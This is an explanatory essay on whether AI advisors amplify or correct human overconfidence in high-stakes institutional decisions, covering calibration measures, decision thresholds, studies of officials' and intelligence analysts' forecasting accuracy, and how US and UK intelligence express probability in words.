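# Whether AI advisors will amplify or correct overconfidence in high-stakes institutional decisions

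## What it means for advice to amplify or correct overconfidence

An AI advisor is a system that gives a person a forecast, an assessment or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. For example, an intelligence analyst might ask one how likely a ceasefire is to hold, a doctor might use one to predict a patient's risk of disease, and a company's managers might use one to estimate next year's demand. People are overconfident when their judgments prove right less often than their confidence implies. They were overconfident long before AI advisors existed, and Friedman (2025) found in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that national security officials are markedly so. AI advice could amplify overconfidence if it makes users more certain than the advice justifies, or correct it if it improves their judgments or makes them doubt the weak ones.

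### Why the level of certainty matters

Many institutional decisions depend on whether a probability exceeds some threshold. A government that would strike a suspected weapons site if it were 95% certain may hold back at 70%. Friedman notes that some courses of action are worth taking only if they are almost certain to succeed. Yet when officials in his surveys gave a statement a 0% or 100% chance of being true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. When a dangerous action requires high certainty, overconfidence leads institutions to take it in cases the threshold was meant to rule out.

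Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the threshold probability as the lowest probability of disease at which further intervention is warranted. The odds of disease are the chance that a patient has it divided by the chance that they don't, so a 10% threshold is odds of 1 to 9. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive cancer exceeds 10% is in effect treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.

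At the other end of the scale, a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so an official who acts only above 90% treats a mistaken action as nine times worse than a missed opportunity. Going from 75% to 90% adds only 15 percentage points, but it triples the odds, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. Someone whose confidence rises that much without good reason becomes willing to take actions whose failure would do three times as much harm, relative to the benefit of success.

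### Measuring confidence against the record

One outcome rarely shows whether a probability was sound. A general who gives a battle a 70% chance of success and then loses may have judged badly or had bad luck. The usual remedy is to collect many judgments and compare them with what happened. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen.

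The confidence gap is the average stated chance of being right minus the share of judgments that were right, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. A study of nurses' judgments in a simulated clinic, *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* (2012), calculated its over/underconfidence score the same way.

Overconfidence in some judgments can cancel out underconfidence in others when they are averaged. Suppose an analyst makes half of her judgments at 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, and makes the other half at 60% and gets 80% of those right. Her average confidence and her share of correct judgments are both 75%, so her gap is zero, although she is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. The nurses' study therefore also computed a calibration score, which squares the difference between confidence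 and the share of correct judgments at each confidence level, then averages the squares, weighted by the number of judgments at each level. The analyst would score 0.04, where perfect calibration scores 0.

Overconfidence and underconfidence also cancel out when results are averaged across people. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), human participants correctly predicted 60.6% of a set of games and expected to get 58.7% right. They were slightly underconfident on average, but the group included both overconfident and underconfident people. An organisation whose average gap between expected and actual accuracy is near zero may still have many people who are far too confident.

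The Brier score measures the quality of stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each statement and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement proved true and 0 if it proved false. A probability of 0.75 scores (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, if the statement proves true, and (0 − 0.75)², or 0.5625, if it proves false. Lower scores are better. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for someone who claims no knowledge.

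The Brier score partly measures discrimination, the ability to tell likely things from unlikely ones, which is a separate skill from calibration. To illustrate the difference, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The patients stay in the same order of risk, so the model discriminates as well as before. But a patient whose risk is 40% is now told it is 4%, declines a biopsy, and may be left with an undiagnosed aggressive cancer. An advisor can rank possibilities very well and still give probabilities that lead to the wrong action.

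### Overconfidence, optimism and rating oneself above others

Researchers have used the word overconfidence for several different things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three. A student who thinks he got five answers right on a ten-question quiz when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who believes her score was the best in the class, when half the class did better, has overplaced herself. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true answer less than half the time.

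When people rate their confidence in a single answer, overestimation and overprecision are the same thing. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone has overestimated both his chance of being right and the precision of his knowledge. Overconfidence here means this excess certainty about particular judgments. It is different from rating oneself above others, which often goes the opposite way. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than everyone else. An analyst can be modest about her standing among colleagues and still be 95% confident in claims about which she should be only 65% confident.

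Optimism is a bias toward expecting the outcomes one wants. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022) reports that trial leaders gave their trials an average 78.8% chance of recruiting as planned, and 42.7% of the trials did so. Those forecasts were both hopeful and too certain, but a forecast can be one without being the other. An analyst who is 95% sure that a hostile state will attack, and whose warnings at that level come true 60% of the time, is overconfident and pessimistic. Advice that only made her more hopeful would not necessarily make her certainty match her record.

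### Amplification and correction

Advice amplifies overconfidence when it widens the user's confidence gap and corrects it when it brings the gap closer to zero. A wide gap among people who have received AI advice does not establish amplification, because they may have started with a gap just as wide or faced harder questions. The second problem arises in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026), a study in which 780 employed adults in Türkiye answered 24 workplace scenarios with AI recommendations and reported their confidence. The correctness of the advice and its expressed confidence were fixed for each scenario, so their effects cannot be cleanly separated from those of the scenario itself, and the paper reports its scenario results as associations. Stronger evidence comes from measuring the same people with and without advice on comparable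 questions, or from assigning the advice at random.

Advice that lowers a user's confidence corrects her overconfidence only if it leaves her with a smaller error. Moving her gap from 15 points to −5 does this, but moving it to −20 leaves her with a larger error in the other direction. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) argues that intelligence training already runs this risk. General warnings against overconfidence, given without knowing which way analysts err or by how much, may mainly make them underconfident, so that their assessments express more doubt than the evidence warrants. A decision-maker who reads "60%" where the record would support 85% may pass up an action that was worth taking.

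Advice can change the gap between a user's confidence and her accuracy by changing either one. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time, and her average confidence is 75% both before and after advice. If the advice raises her accuracy to 75%, the gap closes. If it lowers her accuracy to 50%, the gap widens from 15 to 25 points. Knowing only that users became more accurate, or only that they became more confident, is therefore not enough to tell whether their overconfidence rose or fell.

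### A hundred judgments

These measures can diverge. Suppose an analyst makes 100 judgments, gives each a 75% chance of being right, and gets 60 right. Her confidence gap is 15 percentage points. Each correct judgment adds 0.0625 to her Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.5625, so her average Brier score is 0.2625.

She then takes advice from an AI system and reconsiders. Now 70 of her judgments are right, and she gives each a 90% chance. Each correct judgment adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so her Brier score, the average, is 0.25. The advice has made her right more often and improved her Brier score, but it has also amplified her overconfidence by widening her gap to 20 points.

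Because she gives every judgment the same probability, her Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the square of the confidence gap. The second is the share right multiplied by the share wrong, which is what a perfectly calibrated person with the same answers would score. After the advice, the first part rose from 0.0225 to 0.04 and the second fell from 0.24 to 0.21. Her overall score improved because the gain from better answers outweighed the larger penalty for miscalibration, but her new score of 0.25 is the same as she would have got by saying 50% every time.

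Suppose her institution acts only on judgments held with at least 85% certainty. None of the 100 judgments qualified before the advice, but all of them do afterwards, including the 30 that are wrong.

How bad that is depends on how harmful mistakes are, which the institution's threshold implies. An 85% threshold corresponds to odds of 5.67 to 1, so one wrong action cancels the benefit of 5.67 right ones. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives a formula for net benefit: the share of cases in which one acts rightly, minus the threshold odds times the share in which one acts wrongly. Here, net benefit is 0.70 − 5.67 × 0.30, or −1.00. Doing nothing scores 0, so by the institution's own standard, the improved judgments have left it far worse off.

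| | Right, out of 100 | Stated confidence | Confidence gap | Brier score | Net benefit at an 85% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 60 | 75% | 15 points | 0.2625 | 0 |
| After advice | 70 | 90% | 20 points | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Same answers, calibrated confidence | 70 | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 | 0 |

The last row separates the benefit of the improved answers from the harm of the analyst's certainty. If she had kept those answers but put her confidence at 70%, her Brier score would have been the best of the three and none of her answers would have met the threshold.

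Lowering the threshold to 65% certainty, or odds of about 1.86 to 1, reverses the result. All 100 judgments now meet the threshold both before and after the advice. Net benefit rises from about −0.14 to about 0.14 because the institution would have acted anyway and now acts on better answers. The overconfidence gap widens by the same five points at either threshold. Amplification does harm when it pushes judgments past a threshold that their track record doesn't justify crossing.

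### What the answer depends on

The same advice can correct one person and mislead another, depending on how overconfident each was at the start. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people guess from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then alongside an AI model. Participants' confidence in their own answers moved toward the confidence the model displayed, while their own accuracy stayed flat. For the 201 who were overconfident but less sure than the model, this shift widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and surer than the model, so the shift could narrow that gap. These were online workers on a low-stakes task, and officials with years of experience may respond differently, but any overconfident person who moves toward a surer advisor becomes more overconfident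 unless their accuracy rises at least as much as their confidence.

The advisor's own calibration matters too, since a user who adopts both the answers and the probabilities of an overconfident system becomes overconfident as well. But a well-calibrated advisor may still leave its users overconfident. The model that Li and colleagues used was right on 80% of the questions and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, almost matching its accuracy. Participants working unaided were right about 64% of the time, so 80% confidence in their own answers would have been too high.

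An advisor's effect on the user's judgment depends on how much weight she gives the advice. Researchers measure this weight as the fraction of the distance a person moves from her first estimate to the advisor's. For example, an analyst who starts at 60%, hears 90% and settles on 75% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People can adjust this weight with practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants whose AI displayed too much confidence were misled at first but learned over repeated trials to correct for its bias.

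Errors in advice go uncorrected unless someone checks for them. In the worked example, the harm came from 30 wrong judgments that nobody caught. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without consulting other available information, would leave those judgments uncorrected. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that advice raised people's confidence in themselves and in the system, while they did too little to verify the advice.

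The rest depends on how the institution uses the result: what threshold it sets for action, whether an analyst's 90% estimate reaches the decision-maker unchanged, and whether anyone later compares the estimate with the outcome. Friedman notes that collaboration can weaken individual biases, particularly where members bring different views and information, but that like-minded group members can push one another to more extreme positions. He concludes that it is not obvious whether institutional procedures will amplify, reduce or preserve officials' intuitive overconfidence.

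## How overconfident officials and analysts are

The effect of AI advice depends partly on how overconfident its users already are, and the evidence on national security professionals is mixed. Officials who answer survey questions quickly are far too confident, but some intelligence analysts have been underconfident in forecasts that their managers review.

### Officials' quick judgments

The largest data set comes from Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, for which he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023. They were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College, which prepare officers and civilians for senior posts. About three quarters were serving in the military. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the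 results do not come only from people who enjoy this kind of exercise.

Officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, making 63,130 judgments in all. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

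Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of participants did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Sixteen percent did worse than 0.335, the expected score for someone who picks probabilities at random.

The officials generally gave higher probabilities to the statements that were more likely to be true, but their excess certainty cancelled out the value of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

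Friedman randomly assigned some participants to answer in the standard phrases that US intelligence agencies use instead of percentages. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, so unfamiliarity with percentages does not explain the overconfidence. Participants were more overconfident about forecasts than about present facts, possibly only because the forecasts were harder.

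Experience in national security seems to have done little to reduce overconfidence. Friedman compared the officials with 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one National War College class. In both groups, statements that respondents gave an 80% chance of being true were true 55% of the time. The similarity may partly reflect the questions, since a survey full of surprising facts would make almost anyone look overconfident. But all 19 classes were overconfident, and respondents were overconfident on virtually every subset of questions that Friedman examined.

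A more basic limit is that officials put less effort into the survey than into a real decision and had no staff or documents to consult. Friedman therefore treats their answers as measures of intuition. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions anchor later analysis and officials often decide under time pressure.

### A bias toward false positives

Officials were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. They were off by 33 percentage points on statements they gave a 90% chance of being true, and by 22 points on statements they gave a 10% chance. The two kinds of judgment should have been equally reliable, because giving a statement a 10% chance of being true is the same as giving it a 90% chance of being false.

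The wording of the questions might have caused this, so Friedman tested it with pairs of opposite statements. Half the participants might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them. On average, officials rated a statement about five percentage points more likely just because it was the version they were shown.

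Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked to consider. He gives the example of the 2002 US assessment that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when the tubes were for conventional rockets. Analysts might have been less prone to this error if they had compared the two possible uses instead of asking how likely the nuclear one was.

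### What two minutes of training changed

Friedman also tested whether a warning would help. He randomly selected 689 officials to read one before the survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The warning included a graph of how overconfident earlier participants had been and a statement that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Reading it took two minutes on average.

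Officials who read the training had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). On average, they put their chance of being right at about 73%, compared with 78% in the other group. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this caution. The training contained no information about the questions, so an advisor could in principle reduce overconfidence just by telling users how often people like them are wrong.

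But the gain was modest, and even the trained officials did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question. Friedman surveyed each person only once, so he could not measure whether the effect lasts. The warning also suited these officials because earlier surveys had already shown which way officials like them err.

### Forecasts in intelligence reports

The same warning would have been wrong for the analysts studied in Mandel and Barnes (2014), *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa, written between 2005 and 2011. The 15 specialist analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of the reports. Their managers reviewed the forecasts, often after wide consultation with other experts and officials.

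These forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts were also underconfident, claiming less certainty than their record justified, with a confidence gap of about −7.6 points. They still usually committed to one side, making few forecasts between 40% and 60%.

Underconfidence was greater on the harder forecasts, with a median of 10.6 points compared with 4.4 on the easier ones. This is surprising because hard questions normally produce more overconfidence. Underconfidence was also greater on the forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts cautious, because they had to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and readers and because being wrong on an important issue had serious consequences.

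The good record could partly reflect which forecasts were scored. The main analysis left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities because their outcomes were ambiguous. It also left out forecasts worded too vaguely to translate into a number, such as those using "could" or "might". Mandel and Barnes repeated the scoring with each group included, counting the vague forecasts as 50%. The average Brier score rose to 0.090 in one case and 0.097 in the other, which is still very good.

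American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons have a more mixed record. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 US assessments from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct, though the early ones were far less accurate than the later ones. According to the article's online appendix, only 6 of the 14 judgments stated as certain in 1957 and 1958 proved true, as did 6 of the 17 given a 75% chance. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of the 31 judgments stated as certain proved true, as did 25 of the 33 given a 75% chance.

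Across all the judgments in those tables, the confidence gap was about 36 points in the first period and 3 points in the second. The first figure rests on only 42 judgments, many of them about the same few countries. Still, the drop is too large to dismiss, and it remains when the same countries are compared across the two periods.

Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false positives. In the 1950s the intelligence agencies had repeatedly and wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to countries such as Canada, Italy and Sweden. Miller considers whether new spy satellites explain the change, but the satellites mostly watched countries other than the allies for which the estimates improved. He concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. If he is right, the bias that Friedman found in individuals need not persist in the estimates that institutions produce.

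Friedman also cites an analysis by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of 99 forecasts by US intelligence analysts. The forecasts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. This evidence is weaker than the Canadian data because the forecasts were in words. Other analysts had to infer the probabilities from the reports, so some of the error may come from their interpretations.

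### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, a research team, recruited thousands of volunteers, most with postgraduate degrees, to forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts they made over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time.

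The gap was only about two points, on questions the sponsor had chosen to be difficult. But events the forecasters called certain happened only 84% of the time. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, trace much of this error to people who did not update their forecasts. Forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

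The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training that included a warning about overconfidence. The gap was 4.3 points for people who worked alone without training, 2.0 for those who worked alone with training, and 0.7 for those who had both training and a team. Training mainly made people less sure, while working in a team mainly made them more accurate. The benefit of training lasted through the forecasting year, whereas Friedman's single survey could not show whether a benefit lasts.

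Several features of the tournament probably helped everyone. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, often spent hours a week on research, could revise their forecasts at any time and received regular scores. They also had to assign probabilities that added up to 100% across all possible outcomes, which rules out the excess that Friedman found in his paired questions.

### Whether review explains the difference

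The difference between quick intuitions and reviewed written work could explain only some of these findings. Friedman's officials were overconfident in their quick intuitions and the Canadian analysts were cautious in their reviewed written work, but the other evidence does not fit this pattern.

| Judgments | Review before release | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' survey answers (Friedman) | None | 33 points on statements given 90% |
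| US nuclear estimates, 1957–58 (Miller) | Supervising board | About 36 points |
| US nuclear estimates, 1960–66 (Miller) | Supervising board | About 3 points |
| Canadian forecasts, 2005–11 (Mandel and Barnes) | Managers | −7.6 points |
| Volunteers alone, untrained (Moore and colleagues) | None | 4.3 points |
| Volunteers in teams, trained (Moore and colleagues) | Discussion only | 0.7 points |

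The US intelligence community formally issued its nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958 under a board of senior officials, and they were still severely overconfident, so review does not guarantee caution. Review is also not necessary for good calibration, since the volunteers who worked alone were only slightly overconfident even though nobody checked their forecasts.

Experts can be overconfident even when they have time to think. Moore and colleagues report that the political experts in an earlier long-term study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 points on long-term forecasts in their own fields. Mandel and Barnes point out that those experts knew their forecasts would be anonymous, whereas intelligence analysts are accountable by name for theirs.

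Regular feedback is another possible explanation, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start and did not improve with years of experience. The Canadian analysts were cautious even though they had no systematic feedback on their accuracy. Accountability, knowledge of the subject, time and the freedom to choose questions may all contribute. None of these studies compared the same people's quick and reviewed answers to the same questions, so they cannot separate the causes.

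Review may still make an institution's reports underconfident, even if none of its analysts is underconfident, when a manager averages their opinions. Suppose three analysts each start at 50% and each find a separate piece of evidence that justifies raising the probability to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If the pieces of evidence are independent, together they justify odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%, but a manager who averages the three opinions will report 75%. Mellers and colleagues found that their best method of combining forecasts moved the result further toward 0% or 100%.

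### Why the direction of the error matters

Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60% than 90%, and to apply the same correction to advice from others. This is sound advice for the people he surveyed. They were right on 57% of the statements they gave a 90% chance, and their average Brier score on those statements was about 0.35. Saying 60% instead would have improved it to about 0.25.

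The Canadian forecasts, by contrast, became better calibrated when Mandel and Barnes made them more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. Across all the forecasts, this reduced the typical distance between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

Suppose that events the analysts put at 75% happen 90% of the time, as that adjustment implies. An analyst's expected Brier score is about 0.11 if she says 75% and 0.09 if she says 90%. If an AI advisor persuades her to lower her forecast from 75% to 60%, the expected score rises to 0.18. Her forecast also falls further below an 85% threshold for action, even though the true chance of 90% meets it.

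An AI advisor that always urges caution would help people who are overconfident and harm those who are underconfident. Both may work in the same government. For example, a minister with strong intuitions may be reading a report by analysts who understated their case.

Choosing the right correction requires a record of past judgments, which most institutions lack. Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*) note that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they do not know which biases their analysts have. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy their adjustment without first studying the agencies' own forecasts. The same caution applies to setting up an AI advisor to make an agency's analysts more or less confident.

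## How intelligence reports put uncertainty into words

Intelligence reports mostly express probability through estimative language, which consists of standard phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain". Decision-makers may read a phrase as stronger than the analyst intended, so they can end up overconfident even when the analyst was well calibrated.

### Sherman Kent's odds table

In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates approved a report that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds that meant. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay, he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they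 had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They started again from the odds and settled on five ranges. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious".

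Many of Kent's colleagues resisted. He called them "poets" because they thought a writer could convey only a general sense of likelihood. He conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning however carefully he chose his words. He also saw that his own table could mislead, because calling a 30% chance of something dangerous "unlikely" makes an alarming risk sound reassuring. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his colleagues.

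Usage stayed inconsistent for decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in 1976, but by 2015 its guidance to analysts ruled them out. An old National Security Agency style manual suggested "possible" for 20% confidence and "probable" for 80%. By 2005, the agency was advising writers to use whatever terms they were comfortable with and could defend, according to an internal note in The Intercept's *Write Right* (2018).

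### The US and UK scales

US intelligence agencies now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. In the early 2000s, Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a "yardstick" for putting uncertainty into words. The current version appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), guidance from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for UK analysts.

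| Phrase | Kent, 1964 | US directive | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely (UK: highly likely) | No separate band | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Roughly even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | No such term |
| Realistic possibility | Banned | No such term | 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely (Kent: probably not) | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
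| Very unlikely (UK: highly unlikely) | No separate band | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Almost no chance (UK: remote chance; Kent: almost certainly not) | 2–12% | 1–5% | Above 0 to 5% |

The scales assign different probabilities to the same words. A 40% chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. An 85% chance was "probable" to Kent but is "very likely" under the US directive. The US bands share their end points, so an 80% chance can be either "likely" or "very likely", while the UK bands have gaps between them.

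Official scales also work only if analysts use them. A former analyst reports in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the directive's framework.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Both countries ask analysts to rate the likelihood that a statement is true and, separately, how well founded that estimate is. The second rating, called analytic confidence, is usually low, moderate or high. PHIA tells analysts to base it on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

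Suppose an analyst judges that a general is likely (65%) to support a coup, but has low confidence because the judgment rests on one untested source. "Low confidence" means that the 65% could change a great deal when more evidence arrives, not that the general will probably stay loyal. A second source might move it to 90% or to 40%, with equal chances of each. If the analyst had high confidence, the same source might move it only to 68% or 62%.

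The possible new estimates must average 65% in both cases, because an analyst who expected new evidence to raise her estimate on average should raise it now. But a government that acts only above 85% has good reason to wait for the second source in the low-confidence case, whereas in the high-confidence case no report from that source would change its decision.

Likelihood and confidence ratings are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, gives "almost certainly" with low confidence as an example of a nonsensical pairing. An estimate so close to certainty has to be fairly stable. If an analyst puts an event at 97%, there can be at most a 6% chance that new evidence will lower her estimate to 50%, because otherwise her expected future estimate would be below 97% even if all other evidence raised it to 100%.

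The Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The National Intelligence University found that analysts were confused as well. Agencies defined confidence levels differently, and most reports seemed to use "moderate" by default.

### Iraqi weapons and Abbottabad

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. They attached confidence levels to its main judgments, but the National Intelligence University notes that they did not explain the levels. The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes.

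Part of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes probably were not for centrifuges, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. A separate, well-explained confidence rating could have shown how much depended on disputed or circumstantial evidence. Clearer phrases would not have corrected the mistake, since most agencies had misread the evidence.

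The public version was worded more strongly than the classified one, although the evidence behind the agencies' judgments had not changed. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the public version had dropped phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which turned several of those judgments into statements of fact.

In spring 2011, officials gave President Obama probabilities ranging from 30% or 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama found the discussion confusing and described the odds as fifty-fifty.

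Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single estimate. If four advisors say 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, their average is about 69%, and a president who takes their disagreement to mean "fifty-fifty" has discarded much of what they told him. The spread is better treated as information about how much confidence to place in the estimate. If the advisors disagree because they have seen different evidence, sharing it may change the estimate.

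Bin Laden was there, which does not settle whose probability was best, but the episode does show that numbers make disagreement visible. Obama's advisors disagreed about as widely as Kent's board, whose members were 60 percentage points apart without anyone noticing until Kent asked.

### How readers interpret the same word

Like Kent's colleagues, people in general attach very different probabilities to the same word. According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

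An institution can define its probability phrases by what readers already take them to mean, instead of expecting readers to learn its definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales this way, and readers understood them better than the official US and UK scales of the time.

Printing the numbers also helps if they are next to the phrase they define. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the US directive's phrases. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time when the percentage range was in brackets directly after the phrase, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. Ranges in a table that readers had to click on, or in a pop-up that appeared under the mouse, brought no substantial improvement.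 Some of Kent's supporters had wanted his chart printed inside the back cover of every estimate, but this result suggests that it would have helped few readers.

Even perfectly understood phrases lose information, because each covers a wide range of probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into bands like those that intelligence agencies recommend. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

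### What numbers do to readers and to assessors

PHIA prefers words because percentages can make a judgment look more precise than it is. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers make decision-makers bolder, as that worry implies, and found no sign that they do among 407 national security professionals, most of them military officers.

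In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations and rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and for waiting for more information. One proposed operation was a special forces raid to rescue hostages held in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others read that there was a 65% chance. Among 199 participants who saw only this scenario, support for the raid averaged 5.33 for those given the word and 4.52 for those given the percentage. Support for waiting averaged 3.14 for those given the word and 4.11 for those given the percentage.

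Among the other 208 professionals, who read three scenarios, the effect on support averaged only a tenth of a point and was not statistically significant, although the same version of the hostage scenario again produced a clear drop. A larger group of online participants also became more cautious when they saw numbers. The evidence that numbers don't embolden decision-makers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reliably restrain them.

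How people translate words into numbers may explain part of the caution. One group read that civilian casualties were "unlikely", and the other read that the chance was 35%. But in the survey averages that Friedman and colleagues cite, people take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. They take "likely" to mean 69% and "very likely" to mean 85%, which would give the raid a 59% chance of finding the hostages and bringing them out alive. The numerical version gave 65% and 80%, or 52% overall. Participants who saw numbers may have been more cautious simply because they were reading about a riskier mission. If so, the words made the other participants more confident than the hypothetical analysts intended.

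In the second experiment, the roles were reversed, and the 208 professionals estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven standard phrases. To compare the two groups fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted all the answers to a common set of values. The average Brier score was 14% worse for those who used percentages. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases.

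Phrases such as "very likely" may limit overconfidence. Someone who wants to express slight doubt in numbers might start at 100% and come down to 95%, whereas the nearest phrase may cover probabilities as low as 80%. But the size of the effect depends on how the phrases are scored. The penalty for using numbers fell to 6% when the phrases were given their ordinary meanings. It also came mainly from the weakest assessors, and there was no significant difference between numbers and phrases among the better half. Officials in Friedman's later surveys were still badly overconfident when they used phrases.

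The two experiments suggest that an institution's readers benefit from seeing numbers, but that the people asked to produce them may need training or feedback to avoid overstating their certainty.

### How language models use probability words

Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) describes new policies and standards intended to speed up intelligence agencies' use of AI. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, may therefore read analysts' probability words and write their own.

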